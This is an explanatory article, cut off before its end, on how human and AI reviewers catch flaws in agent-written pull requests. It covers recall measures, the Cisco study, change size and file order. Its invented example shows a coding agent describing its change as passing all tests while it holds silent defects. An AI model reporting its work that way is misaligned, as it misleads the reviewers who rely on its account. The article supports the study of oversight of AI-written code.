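# How diff size, test results and repository context affect human review of AI-written code

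## What a reviewer sees and how catching flaws is measured

In code review, someone other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it goes in. For most of the history of code review, the author was a colleague, but coding agents now write many of the changes that people review. These agents are AI systems that read a project's files, edit them, run commands and deliver a finished change. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites telemetry from more than 10,000 developers in which the time spent reviewing each change rose 91% in teams that had adopted AI heavily. How well reviewers catch flaws may depend on how large the change is, whether the tests passed, and how much of the surrounding program they can see.

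### An invented example

Suppose an online shop keeps its program in a repository, the shared store of a project's code, documents and history. A manager files an issue, or request, asking for free shipping on orders of 50 euros or more after discounts. A coding agent takes the issue and opens a pull request, a proposed change to be reviewed before it is merged into the project. Its description reads "Adds free shipping for large orders. All tests pass." The diff, below the description, shows what the change adds and removes. A plus sign marks an added line, a minus sign would mark a removed one, and the remaining lines are unchanged code around the edit.

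```
shipping.py
 def shipping_cost(order):
+    if order.subtotal > 50:
+        return 0
     return FLAT_RATE

test_shipping.py
+def test_large_order_ships_free():
+    assert shipping_cost(Order(subtotal=80)) == 0
+
+def test_small_order_pays():
+    assert shipping_cost(Order(subtotal=20)) == FLAT_RATE
```

The pull request changes seven lines in two files. The number of lines or files changed is called the change size. Next to the diff are the results of continuous integration (CI), which automatically builds and tests each change, and every check has passed. The reviewer can open the rest of the repository with one click. Developers call the parts of it that bear on the change repository context. Some tools also link to the agent's trajectory, the record of its messages, commands, edits and output.

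This pull request has two flaws. An order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, but the code requires more than 50, so that customer pays for shipping. The second flaw is not visible in the diff. In a file the agent did not change, `subtotal` is defined as the price before discounts, so a 60-euro order with a 20-euro coupon ships free when it should not. A flaw like this, which shows only when someone reads two separate pieces of code together, is a delocalised defect. Both flaws are also silent defects, because the displayed checks do not reveal them. The agent's tests use orders of 80 and 20 euros, which the faulty code handles correctly. A test with an order of exactly 50 euros would be a discriminating test for the first flaw, meaning that it fails on this code and passes on a correct version.

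Review has other purposes besides finding such flaws. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier research on its role in catching poor design and long-term maintenance problems, keeping to a project's conventions, and spreading knowledge of the code. That last benefit can be large. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* relays Microsoft figures in which code authors judged 33% of a reviewer's comments useful when the reviewer was new to that part of the code, and about 67% by the third review. Someone who approved the shipping change and missed both flaws would still have learned where the shop calculates postage. From here on, "catching flaws" means only detecting defects.

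### Recall, false alarms, density and speed

Imagine that an experimenter gives one reviewer 20 pull requests of about 20 lines each. Twelve are correct. The other eight contain ten flaws in total, because two of them have two flaws each, like the shipping change. The reviewer works for 90 minutes and rejects six of the faulty pull requests, after finding one flaw in each, and three of the correct ones.

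| Measure | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, by flaw | flaws found ÷ flaws present | 6 ÷ 10 = 60% |
| Recall, by change (hit rate) | faulty changes rejected ÷ faulty changes | 6 ÷ 8 = 75% |
| False-alarm rate | correct changes rejected ÷ correct changes | 3 ÷ 12 = 25% |
| Defect density | defects found ÷ thousands of lines reviewed | 6 ÷ 0.4 = 15 per thousand lines |
| Defects found per hour | defects found ÷ hours of review | 6 ÷ 1.5 = 4 per hour |

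Recall comes closest to measuring what most people mean by a good reviewer. It is also the hardest measure to obtain, because its denominator includes the flaws that nobody noticed. Recall can be counted by change or by flaw, and the results can differ a good deal. A reviewer who rejects the shipping change because of the 50-euro boundary, but never opens the file that defines `subtotal`, gets full credit by change and only half by flaw.

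Density and speed can be measured without knowing which flaws reviewers missed, so a company can collect them from ordinary work, but both are ambiguous. Fifteen defects per thousand lines might come from a sharp reviewer of good code or a careless reviewer of bad code, and density can fall as a change grows for reasons other than those that affect recall. For speed, Entropic Thoughts, drawing on the book *Making Software*, reports that reviewers find about one defect every ten minutes in the first hour, provided they cover fewer than about 50 lines in that time. This rate is impressive, but it doesn't show how many defects remained in the code.

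Recall can also be misleading on its own. A reviewer who rejects all 20 pull requests has a 100% hit rate because no faulty change gets through, but the review is worthless because it also rejects all twelve correct changes. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) argues that tests of people who check AI-assisted work reward suspicion if they score only hits. The same problem arises with AI overseers. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI models that accept or reject recommendations, explains that a 99% hit rate with a 58% false-alarm rate means catching almost every error but also rejecting most of the correct recommendations.

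Signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that studies how people pick out a signal from noise, turns the two rates into separate measures of skill and of readiness to reject. *The Vibe-Check Protocol* (2026) applies it to students who review code. With H for the hit rate, F for the false-alarm rate, and z for the function that converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

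The first quantity, d′, measures sensitivity, the ability to tell faulty changes from correct ones. The second, c, is the criterion, which falls as the reviewer becomes more willing to reject. The reviewer in the table has a d′ of 0.67 + 0.67, or about 1.35, and a c of zero. For the reviewer who rejects everything, both z values are infinite, so researchers add one half to each count and one to each total. That gives a d′ of −0.18, which means no skill, and a c of −1.68. The distinction matters for any experiment on what reviewers see, because if a red warning leads people to reject more of everything, the hit rate rises but d′ is unchanged.

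Shen and colleagues had AI models review 90 agent-written patches (code changes) to the web framework Django, of which 55 were wrong and 35 correct. The strongest reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 on its high-effort setting, accepted 25 of the wrong patches and rejected 2 of the correct ones, so its hit rate was 55% and its false-alarm rate 6%. The benefit to a team depends on how many incoming patches are wrong. If 16.7% are wrong, this reviewer raises the share of merged patches that are correct from 83.3% with no reviewer to 91.2%.

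A rejection can also be right by luck, as when a reviewer turns down the shipping change because of a variable name. Some studies therefore check the reviewer's stated reason. In the Django experiment, AI coders checked the 205 rejections of wrong patches and found that in most of them the reviewer had named the defect that made the patch wrong.

### How researchers know which changes are wrong

All of these rates except density and speed require someone to know which flaws each change actually contains. Each of the four common ways to find this out misses something.

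Researchers can measure how well reviewers catch flaws by planting defects in the code. In *The effects of change decomposition on code review* (2018), di Biase and colleagues asked 28 developers and students to use GitHub to review about 100 changed lines across seven files, with three planted defects. They measured defects found, false positives and review time separately. Planting defects lets researchers calculate what share of them reviewers catch, but not what share of any other flaws, and invented defects may be easier or harder to spot than the ones agents make. Changes meant to be defect-free can also have real weaknesses. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 65 planted defects and 69 defect-free controls. Three of the models rejected controls a total of 113 times, always because they judged the tests inadequate.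 These rejections counted as false alarms, but most identified real weaknesses.

Hidden tests are the standard way to check code that agents write. In the benchmark SWE-bench, an agent writes a fix for a real GitHub issue, which is then run against tests the agent never saw. These tests can miss flaws in anything they don't cover. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) describes an issue in the plotting library seaborn about missing values in two inputs, x and y. The test covers only the case in which both have missing values, so an incorrect patch passed. Such gaps are common. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that 29.6% of test-passing patches behaved differently from the reference fix, though a difference doesn't prove that a patch is wrong. Tests also leave out requirements that a project's maintainers raise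 only in review. *SWE-Gate* (2026) describes a patch for the Python library Pydantic that could pass the functional test and still break compatibility.

Hidden tests can also fail correct patches by checking for details that nobody requested. Shen and colleagues took their labels from a strengthened set of tests and then rechecked all 90. Eight patches labelled wrong turned out to be correct, mostly because a test had required something like a specific helper function name, and three labelled correct turned out to be wrong. After these corrections, an AI model judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, and did not require it for 32. Some approvals counted as missed flaws may therefore have been correct.

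Later bug fixes provide evidence from real use of flaws that reviewers missed. Suppose a customer complains about the 50-euro boundary and a developer replaces the faulty line. A method called SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, traces the removed line back to the change that added it, which here is the agent's pull request. But if the agent had forgotten to exclude heavy parcels, the fix would only add lines, and SZZ would have nothing to trace. *Evaluating SZZ Implementations* (2023) lists this among several limitations. To check the method, *Evaluating SZZ Implementations Through a Developer-informed Oracle* (2021) collected fixes in which the developer had named the change that caused the bug. No version of SZZ can count a bug that nobody has reported yet.

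Cruder measures mislead more easily. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) checked whether developers with a merged pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. They did so 5.3 percentage points more often after AI-labelled changes, but new-feature work also followed 4.8 points more often. These developers were busier overall, so the extra bug fixes don't show that the AI-labelled changes were of lower quality.

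The last option is to ask a maintainer. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, did this in *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). Four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without knowing who or what had written them. Maintainers notice things that no test covers, but their verdicts mix defects with style, since the permitted reasons for rejection included code quality as well as broken functionality. The verdicts are also noisy. METR included 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged years before, and the maintainers accepted only about 68% of them. Benchmarks built on reviewers' past comments have a similar problem, and *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (2026) describes such comments as noisy and incomplete.

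The choice among these strongly affects measured recall. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports that the best AI reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that humans had caught before merging, but 64.2% of those that humans found only afterwards. The first group is probably easier, since it contains only flaws that a person noticed in time. In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), the strongest agent detected about a third of a different set of real defects. The two benchmarks also differ in their models and scoring, so the gap between them has more than one cause, but a recall figure means little unless readers know which flaws are in the denominator.

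### Merge rates, comments and review time

Merges, comments and timestamps don't show whether code is flawed, though they are tempting substitutes for a direct measure because projects record them automatically. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8% between each person's earlier and later reviews. The reviewers may have grown lax or the agents may have improved, and merge rates are ambiguous in the same way. The researchers acknowledge that they lack the measure of code quality needed to distinguish the two explanations.

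Comments also fail as a measure, because people do not always write down what they notice, and much of what they write is about other things. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized*, gave 447 Microsoft engineers four code snippets with between zero and four seeded bugs. Some participants left no comments even on the buggy snippets, so the researchers made at least one comment compulsory partway through, but a compulsory comment need not be about a bug. Comments can also make reviews seem worse at finding bugs than they are. A 2015 Microsoft paper reported that only about 15% of comments point to a possible defect, and argued from this that reviews often fail to find bugs. Entropic Thoughts objects that this is a share of comments and not of defects. At four comments per review, 15% would still be 0.6 possible defects per review.

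Time is the most promising of the three, at least in a laboratory. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) watched 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent that sometimes delivered silent defects. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not. Some of that difference may be time spent repairing the defect after finding it. Time is a less reliable measure in project records, because it is usually counted from when the pull request opens and so includes waiting. Yu and colleagues found that the median delay rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while comments per review fell by 22%, and they attribute the delay mainly to longer queues.

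### Three kinds of evidence

Few studies measure which known flaws people catch in real pull requests from AI agents. Most of the evidence comes from settings that are only partly similar.

Experiments with human reviewers and human-written code are good at isolating causes. The 2018 experiment, for example, gave half its participants one combined pull request and the other half the same changes split in two. Whether the results apply to agents' code depends partly on whether people read differently when they believe an AI wrote it. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026), an experiment with 385 participants, found no supported effect of a "human" or "AI" label on whether people accepted right and wrong revisions, and Butler and colleagues found none on ratings of the code. These results are mildly reassuring, but both experiments changed the label on the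 same code, so they don't show whether agents' mistakes are harder to see than people's.

Studies of humans reviewing AI-written code are closer to the question, but each has limitations. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* worked on single functions alongside the agent instead of receiving a finished pull request in a large project. METR used real projects and their maintainers, but could not show them live CI results. Records of everyday reviewing, such as those in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), show review activity but not whether reviewers caught flaws. Surveys, such as Rahman and colleagues' survey of 239 practitioners, show only what people believe they do.

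AI reviewers of AI-written code are cheap and repeatable. Shen and colleagues ran 810 reviews for about $33 in model fees, and the same model could review a patch three times with no memory of earlier attempts, which a human reviewer can't do. Such experiments can show that the material was enough for some reader to find the flaw, but not whether a tired person with a queue of twenty pull requests would find it. AI reviewers may also remember the official fixes. Given only the text of the issues, Opus 5.5 reproduced 67% of the official fixes' changed lines that were not in that text. Reviews in which such memories seemed decisive accepted wrong patches more often (71% against 46%), though harder patches might also explain the difference. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that an AI author and an AI reviewer may share the same failure modes if they rely on related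 models or training sources. A person might easily see a flaw that an AI reviewer misses for that reason.

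## How defect detection changes as a change gets larger

A common guideline is to review no more than 200 to 400 lines of code at a time. The numbers come from a study that SmartBear ran at Cisco Systems and finished in May 2006, using a review tool that SmartBear sold. Reviewers found fewer defects per line when they had more lines to read. This result can't establish that reviewers miss a larger share of the defects in large changes, although many people have drawn that conclusion and it may well be true.

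### What the Cisco study counted

Over ten months, 50 developers working on Cisco's MeetingPlace conferencing software reviewed every change before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines, according to SmartBear's own summary in AgileConnection, *The Largest Case Study of Code Reviews—Ever*. The average review was 1,280 lines, more than three times the limit the study later recommended, although a few very large reviews may account for much of that average. Reviewers saw the old and new code side by side and clicked on a line to comment on it or log a defect. The review software recorded the number of lines covered, hours spent and defects logged.

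SmartBear did not fully trust those logs. *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, a blog post about the study's chapter in a SmartBear book, explains that the company recounted the defects in 300 randomly chosen reviews by reading the discussions. A "defect" meant any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. In the free-shipping example, this definition would cover both correcting the 50-euro boundary and giving one of the tests a clearer name.

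AgileConnection also mentions a random sample of 300 reviews, but describes them as reviews to which the author had added explanatory notes beforehand. The defect counts probably come from a different sample, because reviews with such notes had hardly any defects, whereas the recounted reviews averaged 32 defects per thousand lines.

Reviewers found no defects in 61% of the recounted reviews. In the rest, defect density was spread fairly evenly between 10 and 130 defects per thousand lines. Reviews of fewer than 200 lines often had several times the average density, so AgileConnection calls 200 lines a good limit and 400 the absolute maximum.

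This advice often comes with a stronger claim, that reviewers will find most of the defects. SmartBear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* says that teams will get a "70-90% yield" if they stay under 200 to 400 lines and spread the review over no more than 60 to 90 minutes. Yield here means recall, as the white paper explains that reviewers would find seven to nine of ten existing defects. It gives no measurement to support the figure, and recall can't be calculated from the data that the software recorded at Cisco, because they don't include the number of defects that reviewers missed.

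SmartBear had a commercial interest in the result. Its founder, Jason Cohen, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that the study used the company's own tool, and SmartBear cites the study in promotional material for that tool. This is a reason to be careful with the study's comparisons, though it doesn't make the counts wrong. According to the white paper, lightweight reviews found as many bugs as formal inspections, but Cisco didn't also run formal inspections of the same software.

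### Why lower density need not mean lower recall

AgileConnection treats density as a measure of how effective a review is. If two people review the same code and one finds more defects, that person did the better job, and dividing by the number of lines is supposed to extend the comparison to reviews of different sizes. The comparison is sound for the same code, because both people had the same defects to find. Extending it to different changes works only if large and small changes contain equally many defects per line. The reason is a simple identity:

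defects found ÷ lines = (defects present ÷ lines) × (defects found ÷ defects present)

The density found equals the true density multiplied by recall. When the density found is lower in large changes, the true density, recall, or both may be lower. The table shows invented cases, with densities per thousand lines.

| Change | Lines | Defects present | Defects found | True density | Density found | Recall |
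|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, new code | 200 | 4 | 3 | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| Large, new code | 1,000 | 20 | 5 | 20 | 5 | 25% |
| Large, mostly renaming | 1,000 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 75% |

The large change made up of new code has as many defects per line as the small one. The reviewer's recall drops to a third of its level on the small change, so the number of defects found per line also drops to a third. SmartBear interprets its data this way. The other large change contains the same 200 lines of new code as the small one, plus 800 lines in which the agent renamed a variable. The reviewer finds the same three of the four defects, but the number found per line drops to a fifth because the change is five times as long.

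The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a 1,000-line change is unusually buggy, with 40 defects, and the reviewer finds 15. The density found is 15 per thousand lines, the same as for the small change, but recall has halved to 37.5%. A constant density of found defects could therefore hide a serious decline in recall.

Large changes in real projects can differ from small ones in content as well as size. Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues, in *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), collected a year of changes to Mozilla, the project behind the Firefox browser. The median change was 34 lines, and the largest, an imported software library, was about 1.1 million. Reviewers are unlikely to find defects in imported code at the same rate as in 34 lines of new logic.

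Small changes also produce extreme defect densities by chance. A single defect in a 10-line change gives a density of 100 per thousand lines, while a 1,000-line change would need 100 defects to match it. Even if true density and recall were the same at every size, a chart of individual reviews would show both the highest densities and many zeros among the small changes. This effect could explain some of the pattern in the Cisco data, where most reviews found nothing and the highest densities came from small reviews.

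### Size, reading speed and session length

A reviewer might do worse on a large change because they hurry, get tired, or have more to keep in mind. Only the last is an effect of size itself. A team could deal with haste and fatigue by allowing more time or more breaks, without making its changes smaller.

Reading speed was strongly associated with defect density at Cisco. According to the chapter, as quoted in the blog post, reviewers who read fewer than 400 lines per hour were better than average at finding defects, but when reviewers read more than 450 lines per hour, defect density was below average in 87% of cases. According to AgileConnection, anyone going faster than 1,000 lines per hour probably isn't looking at the code at all.

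These figures are also hard to interpret because density equals defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour, so faster reading can lower it even when reviewers find just as many defects per hour. A reviewer who finds 15 defects an hour at any speed will find 50 per thousand lines when reading 300 lines an hour, but only 15 per thousand when reading 1,000. If the same change were read faster, that decline would mean more missed defects, since the reviewer would have less time to find them. But the Cisco data compare different changes, and people may read quickly where they can see that there is little to find, as in a long list of renamed variables.

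If reviewers found defects at a constant hourly rate, they found fewer per line in large changes only because they spent less time on each line, whereas a falling rate would mean that large changes also made review less effective in some other way. According to the blog post, the study's chapter calls the rate constant and notes that 94% of reviews found fewer than 20 defects per hour, regardless of size. But that figure is only an upper limit, and reviews that found nothing, which were the majority of the recounted sample, automatically fall below it. *Proof your thousand-line pull requests result in more bugs* (2020) describes the same Cisco data differently, with a rate that starts to fall above 300 lines and tails off significantly above 500. Because these accounts disagree about the rate, they don't settle whether less time per line fully explains the drop in defects found per line.

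AgileConnection derives the advice to stop after an hour by combining a maximum of 400 lines with a maximum speed of 400 lines an hour. The conclusion doesn't follow, since a careful person reading 200 lines an hour would need two hours for the same 400 lines. AgileConnection also cites research showing that concentration declines after 60 to 90 minutes, and the blog post says the Cisco study itself observed a steep decline after about an hour. Either would be a better reason for taking a break than the calculation based on line limits.

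Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, provide better evidence on speed. They analysed two sets of programs, one of 371 and one of 246, by developers following the Personal Software Process, a method in which people record every defect they find in their own work and the stage at which they find it. The records include defects found after the review, during compiling and testing, so the researchers could estimate what share each review had caught. Slower reviews caught more, even after the analysis accounted for developers' ability. At 200 lines an hour or less, code reviews caught more than half of the defects. However, the developers were checking their own programs at a pace they chose, and someone who reads a stranger's code, or an agent's, starts with much less knowledge of it.

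### Bugs that got past review

Kononenko and colleagues examined 28,127 reviews of Mozilla changes made in 2013, using the SZZ algorithm to trace later bug fixes back to those changes. They concluded that 54% of the reviews had approved a change that contained a bug. Larger changes and changes that touched more files were more likely to be approved with a bug.

The association between a change's size and its probability of introducing a bug is fairly large. The researchers fitted a linear model in which the outcome is 1 if the change introduced a bug and 0 if it did not, and the coefficient on the logarithm of lines changed is 0.102. Assuming natural logarithms, a 340-line change has a predicted probability of introducing a bug about 23 percentage points higher than a 34-line change with the same number of files, reviewer experience and so on. For comparison, Mozilla's additional "super review"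 by a senior developer is associated with a reduction of about 14 points. The researchers excluded changes of more than 650 lines, so they did not measure the association for very large changes.

It is also a poor measure of recall. A change counts as buggy if it contains at least one bug, and a larger change has more chances to contain one. Suppose that code has 20 defects per thousand lines and reviewers catch 75% of them regardless of the change's size, leaving five per thousand lines. If these are scattered at random, about 16% of 34-line changes will still contain a defect after review, and about 82% of 340-line changes will. The share of changes with a missed bug rises fivefold, even though reviewers catch the same share of defects. This measure can therefore make recall seem to fall with size because larger changes have more defects in total. Density can have the same effect because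 larger changes may have fewer defects per line.

The study's method of identifying bugs may exaggerate the association further. Mozilla's tracker didn't distinguish bug reports from feature requests, so the researchers treated all later work as bug fixes. When a developer rewrites a line to add a feature, SZZ therefore marks the change that last modified that line as having introduced a bug. A 340-line change is more likely to be wrongly marked this way than a 34-line change, because it has more lines that someone might later rewrite.

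Krutauz, Dey and colleagues (2020) give a more general reason for caution in *Do Code Review Measures Explain the Incidence of Post-Release Defects?* They repeated a well-known study of Qt, a toolkit for building applications, with the original data and methods, then applied the same methods to Google's Chrome browser. The models related the number of defects users reported after a release to measures of how developers had reviewed each part of the program. These measures included the number of reviewers, the length of discussions, and the number of "rushed" reviews (those faster than 200 lines an hour).

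Many of these measures are correlated, so analysts have to drop some before fitting a model, and the measures' apparent influence depended heavily on which ones they dropped. Models with no review measures fitted the data as well or better. The number of earlier defects, component size and authorship were most strongly related to later defects. When the researchers mapped how all the variables related to one another, they found no direct link from review measures to later defects. Changes without discussion, for example, tended to be in files with a history of defects.

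This result weakens the case for rules about review speed more than the case for small changes. The amount of code changed in a component was one of the few measures that reliably predicted later defects. But that may be because changing more code creates more defects, even if people review it equally well. Krutauz and colleagues also added up reviews by directory, which could hide an effect of rushing on individual changes.

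*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* draws on a Microsoft study by Bosu, Greiler and Bird, *Characteristics of Useful Code Reviews* (2015), which found that the more files a change contained, the smaller the share of comments that were useful to its author. This also suggests that reviewers detect defects less reliably in larger changes, but the evidence has a similar weakness. A reviewer who found every bug in a 20-file change and also made 30 remarks about formatting would lower the share of useful comments without missing anything.

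### Experiments and benchmarks with known flaws

The difficulties with density and later bug reports largely disappear when researchers know in advance which flaw a reviewer should catch. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, by Singh and colleagues, 385 people each reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to the code. The researchers varied whether the code was simple or complex and whether the revision was right or wrong, so they knew in advance which revisions reviewers should reject. Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex, a statistically significant difference. Because the researchers controlled the complexity, the result doesn't depend on which code a team happens to put into its large changes.

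Complexity is different from length, since thirty lines of nested conditions can be harder to follow than 300 lines of configuration. The participants also knew which revision they had to judge, whereas much of the work in reviewing a long diff is noticing where to look. The experiment therefore supports one explanation for a size effect, that reviewers rely more on what they are shown when code takes more effort to review. It doesn't estimate the effect of adding lines. A higher rate of wrong acceptances also doesn't by itself show a loss of skill, because people may accept more revisions, right or wrong, when they feel unsure.

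The closest thing to a direct test of size, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, used AI reviewers. It gave ten AI models 1,000 pull requests from public projects, with a median size of 189 changed lines. Each contained a bug that a person had identified, either during the original review or after merging. The models could explore the repository and were not told that there was a bug. A panel of three AI models, two of which were also among the ten tested, decided by majority vote whether each review had identified the recorded bug. Since each pull request is scored on only one bug, a reviewer doesn't fail on a large change merely because it has more places for a bug to slip through.

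The researchers then estimated how the odds of detecting a bug varied with the characteristics of the pull request, the repository and the bug. Odds are the probability of detection divided by the probability of a miss, so a 70% chance corresponds to odds of 2.33. An increase of one standard deviation in the logarithm of changed lines multiplied the odds by 0.591, which would reduce a 70% chance of detection to 58%. Each further kind of content in the change, such as tests or configuration files alongside source code, multiplied the odds by 0.795, which would reduce a 70% chance to 65%.

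The purpose of a change also affected how hard it was to review. With size and the other characteristics held constant, the odds of detecting a defect were about half as high in pull requests that fixed a bug as in those that added a feature (an odds ratio of 0.521). A short bug fix may therefore need as much care as a much longer feature.

The researchers suggest that larger diffs dilute the reviewer's attention. If so, the dilution mostly matters after the reviewer opens the right file, which is when most misses occurred. The reviewing models inspected the file containing the bug in 95.6% of runs, commented on that file in 80.2%, and identified the bug in 56.2%. Inspecting a file doesn't mean reading all of it carefully, since a model can load 500 lines and examine only a few of them closely.

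The researchers point out that these are associations, and that something other than size may explain part of them. They adjusted for each bug's severity and whether it was visible in the diff, but relied on an AI model to label both. Long changes are also likely to contain other bugs. The standard instructions encouraged the AI reviewers to report only important findings, so a reviewer could use its short list for other genuine bugs, get no credit for them, and miss the target bug without having reviewed the change badly.

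The benchmark allows a limited comparison with people because it records which bugs human reviewers caught before merging and which they let through. People did relatively better than the models on maintainability problems and relatively worse on severe bugs and reliability problems. The reported differences concern the kind of bug, not the size of the diff, so they give no reason to think that people are immune to the effect, but they also don't show that people are equally affected.

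### Whether a line limit is justified

There is reasonably good evidence that AI reviewers are more likely to miss a bug in a larger change. The same is probably true of people, given how complexity affects their decisions, but the size of the effect is unknown. None of these studies tested people on the same bug in changes of different lengths. An experimenter could plant one bug in diffs of 50, 200 and 800 lines, assign the diffs to reviewers at random, and give some reviewers a fixed time and others as long as they wanted. Comparing the timed and untimed groups would show how much of any decline in detection was due to haste.

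The evidence for a specific limit is much weaker. SmartBear's own documents place the decline in defect density above 200 lines in one passage and above 300 in another. The benchmark can't locate a threshold either, because its model assumes a smooth relationship with the logarithm of lines. Going from 40 to 200 lines has the same estimated effect on the odds as going from 200 to 1,000, since both are fivefold increases. The model would not show a sudden drop at 400 lines even if there were one.

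In practice, a line limit is mostly a time limit, because the number of lines someone can review in a session is their reading speed multiplied by the session's length. A reviewer who reads 200 lines an hour for one hour covers 200 lines, and one who reads 500 lines an hour for 90 minutes covers 750. These speeds and durations all fall within the recommendations already described, but the resulting limits differ by a factor of nearly four. Formal inspections are slower still, averaging nine hours per 200 lines according to SmartBear's white paper.

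Fixed size limits also ignore what the lines contain. The developers of Chromium, the open-source project on which Chrome is based, suggest keeping changes below 500 lines including tests, but they allow exceptions. For example, they say 200 lines of production code with 600 lines of tests might be fine, especially if the tests follow a regular pattern. This seems more sensible than a strict cut-off. It is just as important to allow for small changes that need a long review. A 40-line change to how a shop charges its customers may deserve an hour.

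Practitioners seem to want smaller changes from agents. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, respondents gave more weight to limited change size when judging AI-written pull requests than when judging human-written ones. A team could reasonably consider dividing a change once it reaches 200 or 400 lines, as long as nobody assumes a 150-line change is safe because it is short. However, a reviewer who sees only one part of a divided change may miss a defect that depends on another part. The benchmark paper recommends stronger AI models and more careful human review for pull requests that are large or mix several kinds of content.

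## Order, splitting and grouping of a large diff

If reviewers miss more flaws in large changes, a team can ask for smaller changes or present the same lines in a different arrangement. GitHub lists changed files alphabetically, so `shipping.py` comes before `test_shipping.py`. A tool could instead put related functions next to each other, or the author could split the change into several pull requests. Rearranging or splitting a change leaves the code and its flaws the same, so any benefit must come from how reviewers read it.

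Researchers give two reasons why the arrangement of a diff might matter. The first is attention decrement, the tendency to pay less attention to later items in a sequence, which should make any flaw near the end of a diff harder to catch. The second is the limit on working memory, which holds information for a short time while a person thinks. A reviewer of the free-shipping change has to remember that the code compares `subtotal` with 50 while checking how another file defines `subtotal`, and every unrelated function in between makes forgetting more likely. This limit should matter most for delocalised defects, where the distance between the pieces matters more than their position in the diff.

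### Files at the end of the list

Reviewers often read files in the order the tool shows them. Bacchelli (2022) reports that reviewers began with the first file shown in more than half of reviews, and that almost 40% of their moves between files were to the next one in the list. *On the Need for a New Generation of Code Review Tools* (Baum and Schneider, 2016), which drew on interviews with 24 software professionals, reports that many reviewers looked for an order that would help them understand the change but often used the tool's order instead.

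In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) began by collecting 219,476 pull requests from 138 popular Java projects, of which 26,685 had at least one comment from a human reviewer. Files further down a pull request's file list received fewer comments (a rank correlation of −0.20). The pattern remained after the researchers accounted for the number of lines changed, the number of commenters and whether the file was a test. It could also arise because reviewers might mention a recurring problem only in the first file where they see it, but the researchers found such comments in 8 of 100 pull requests they read.

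To measure detection directly, the researchers also ran an online experiment. Each of 106 participants, most of them software developers, reviewed a Java change of five files, each 44 to 63 lines long. Nobody told them that two of the files each contained a planted defect. In one, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 should have received a 10% discount, but the code required a level above 2, so level 2 customers got no discount. This is the same kind of mistake as the 50-euro boundary. In the other, a missing `break` statement doubled the shipping cost for the United Kingdom. One group saw the discount file first and the shipping file last, and the other group saw the two swapped.

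| Planted defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong discount boundary | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) | 2.75 |
| Missing `break` | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) | 1.44 |

When the file with the discount defect came last, the chance of finding the defect fell from 61% to 36%, a drop of about two-fifths. The odds fell by 64%. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) cites this result as bugs in the first file being 64% more likely to be detected. This confuses odds with probability and leaves out that the effect on the other defect was not statistically significant.

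Fregnan and colleagues suggest that position mattered less for the missing `break` because reviewers can recognise it as a familiar pattern, whereas they have to compare the code with its documentation to find the discount defect. This is plausible, but participants found each defect more often when it came first, and the difference between the two odds ratios is small enough to be chance. The results fit the same moderate effect of position on both defects about as well as they fit an effect on only one.

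The first file was on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes, and the last for 6.1. People don't necessarily read what is on screen, and they may leave the first file open while they work out what the change is for. Still, no code connected the two faulty files, so fading attention is a more natural explanation for the effect of file position than difficulty relating distant pieces of code. Reviewers don't seem to notice this effect, since 73% of participants said position had not influenced whether they found the discount defect.

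In everyday projects, any effect of file position looks much smaller. Rahman, Codabux and Roy examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next pull request to change each file included a bug fix to it. It did for 56.7% of files listed first and 61.5% of files listed thirtieth. The measure is crude because it treats a commit as a bug fix if its message contains a word such as "fix" or "error". Also, only pull requests with at least 30 files have a thirtieth file, so the comparison mixes the effect of position with that of size.

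A tool could put the files that most need attention at the top. In *Assessing the Impact of File Ordering Strategies on Code Review Process*, a study of the programming tool IntelliJ IDEA, Bagirov, Derakhshanfar and Kalina (2023) found that listing the files with the largest diffs first placed those needing the most review effort higher than alphabetical order did. But any such order pushes other files towards the end, so it helps only if the tool correctly identifies the risky files.

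### Working memory and the order of changes

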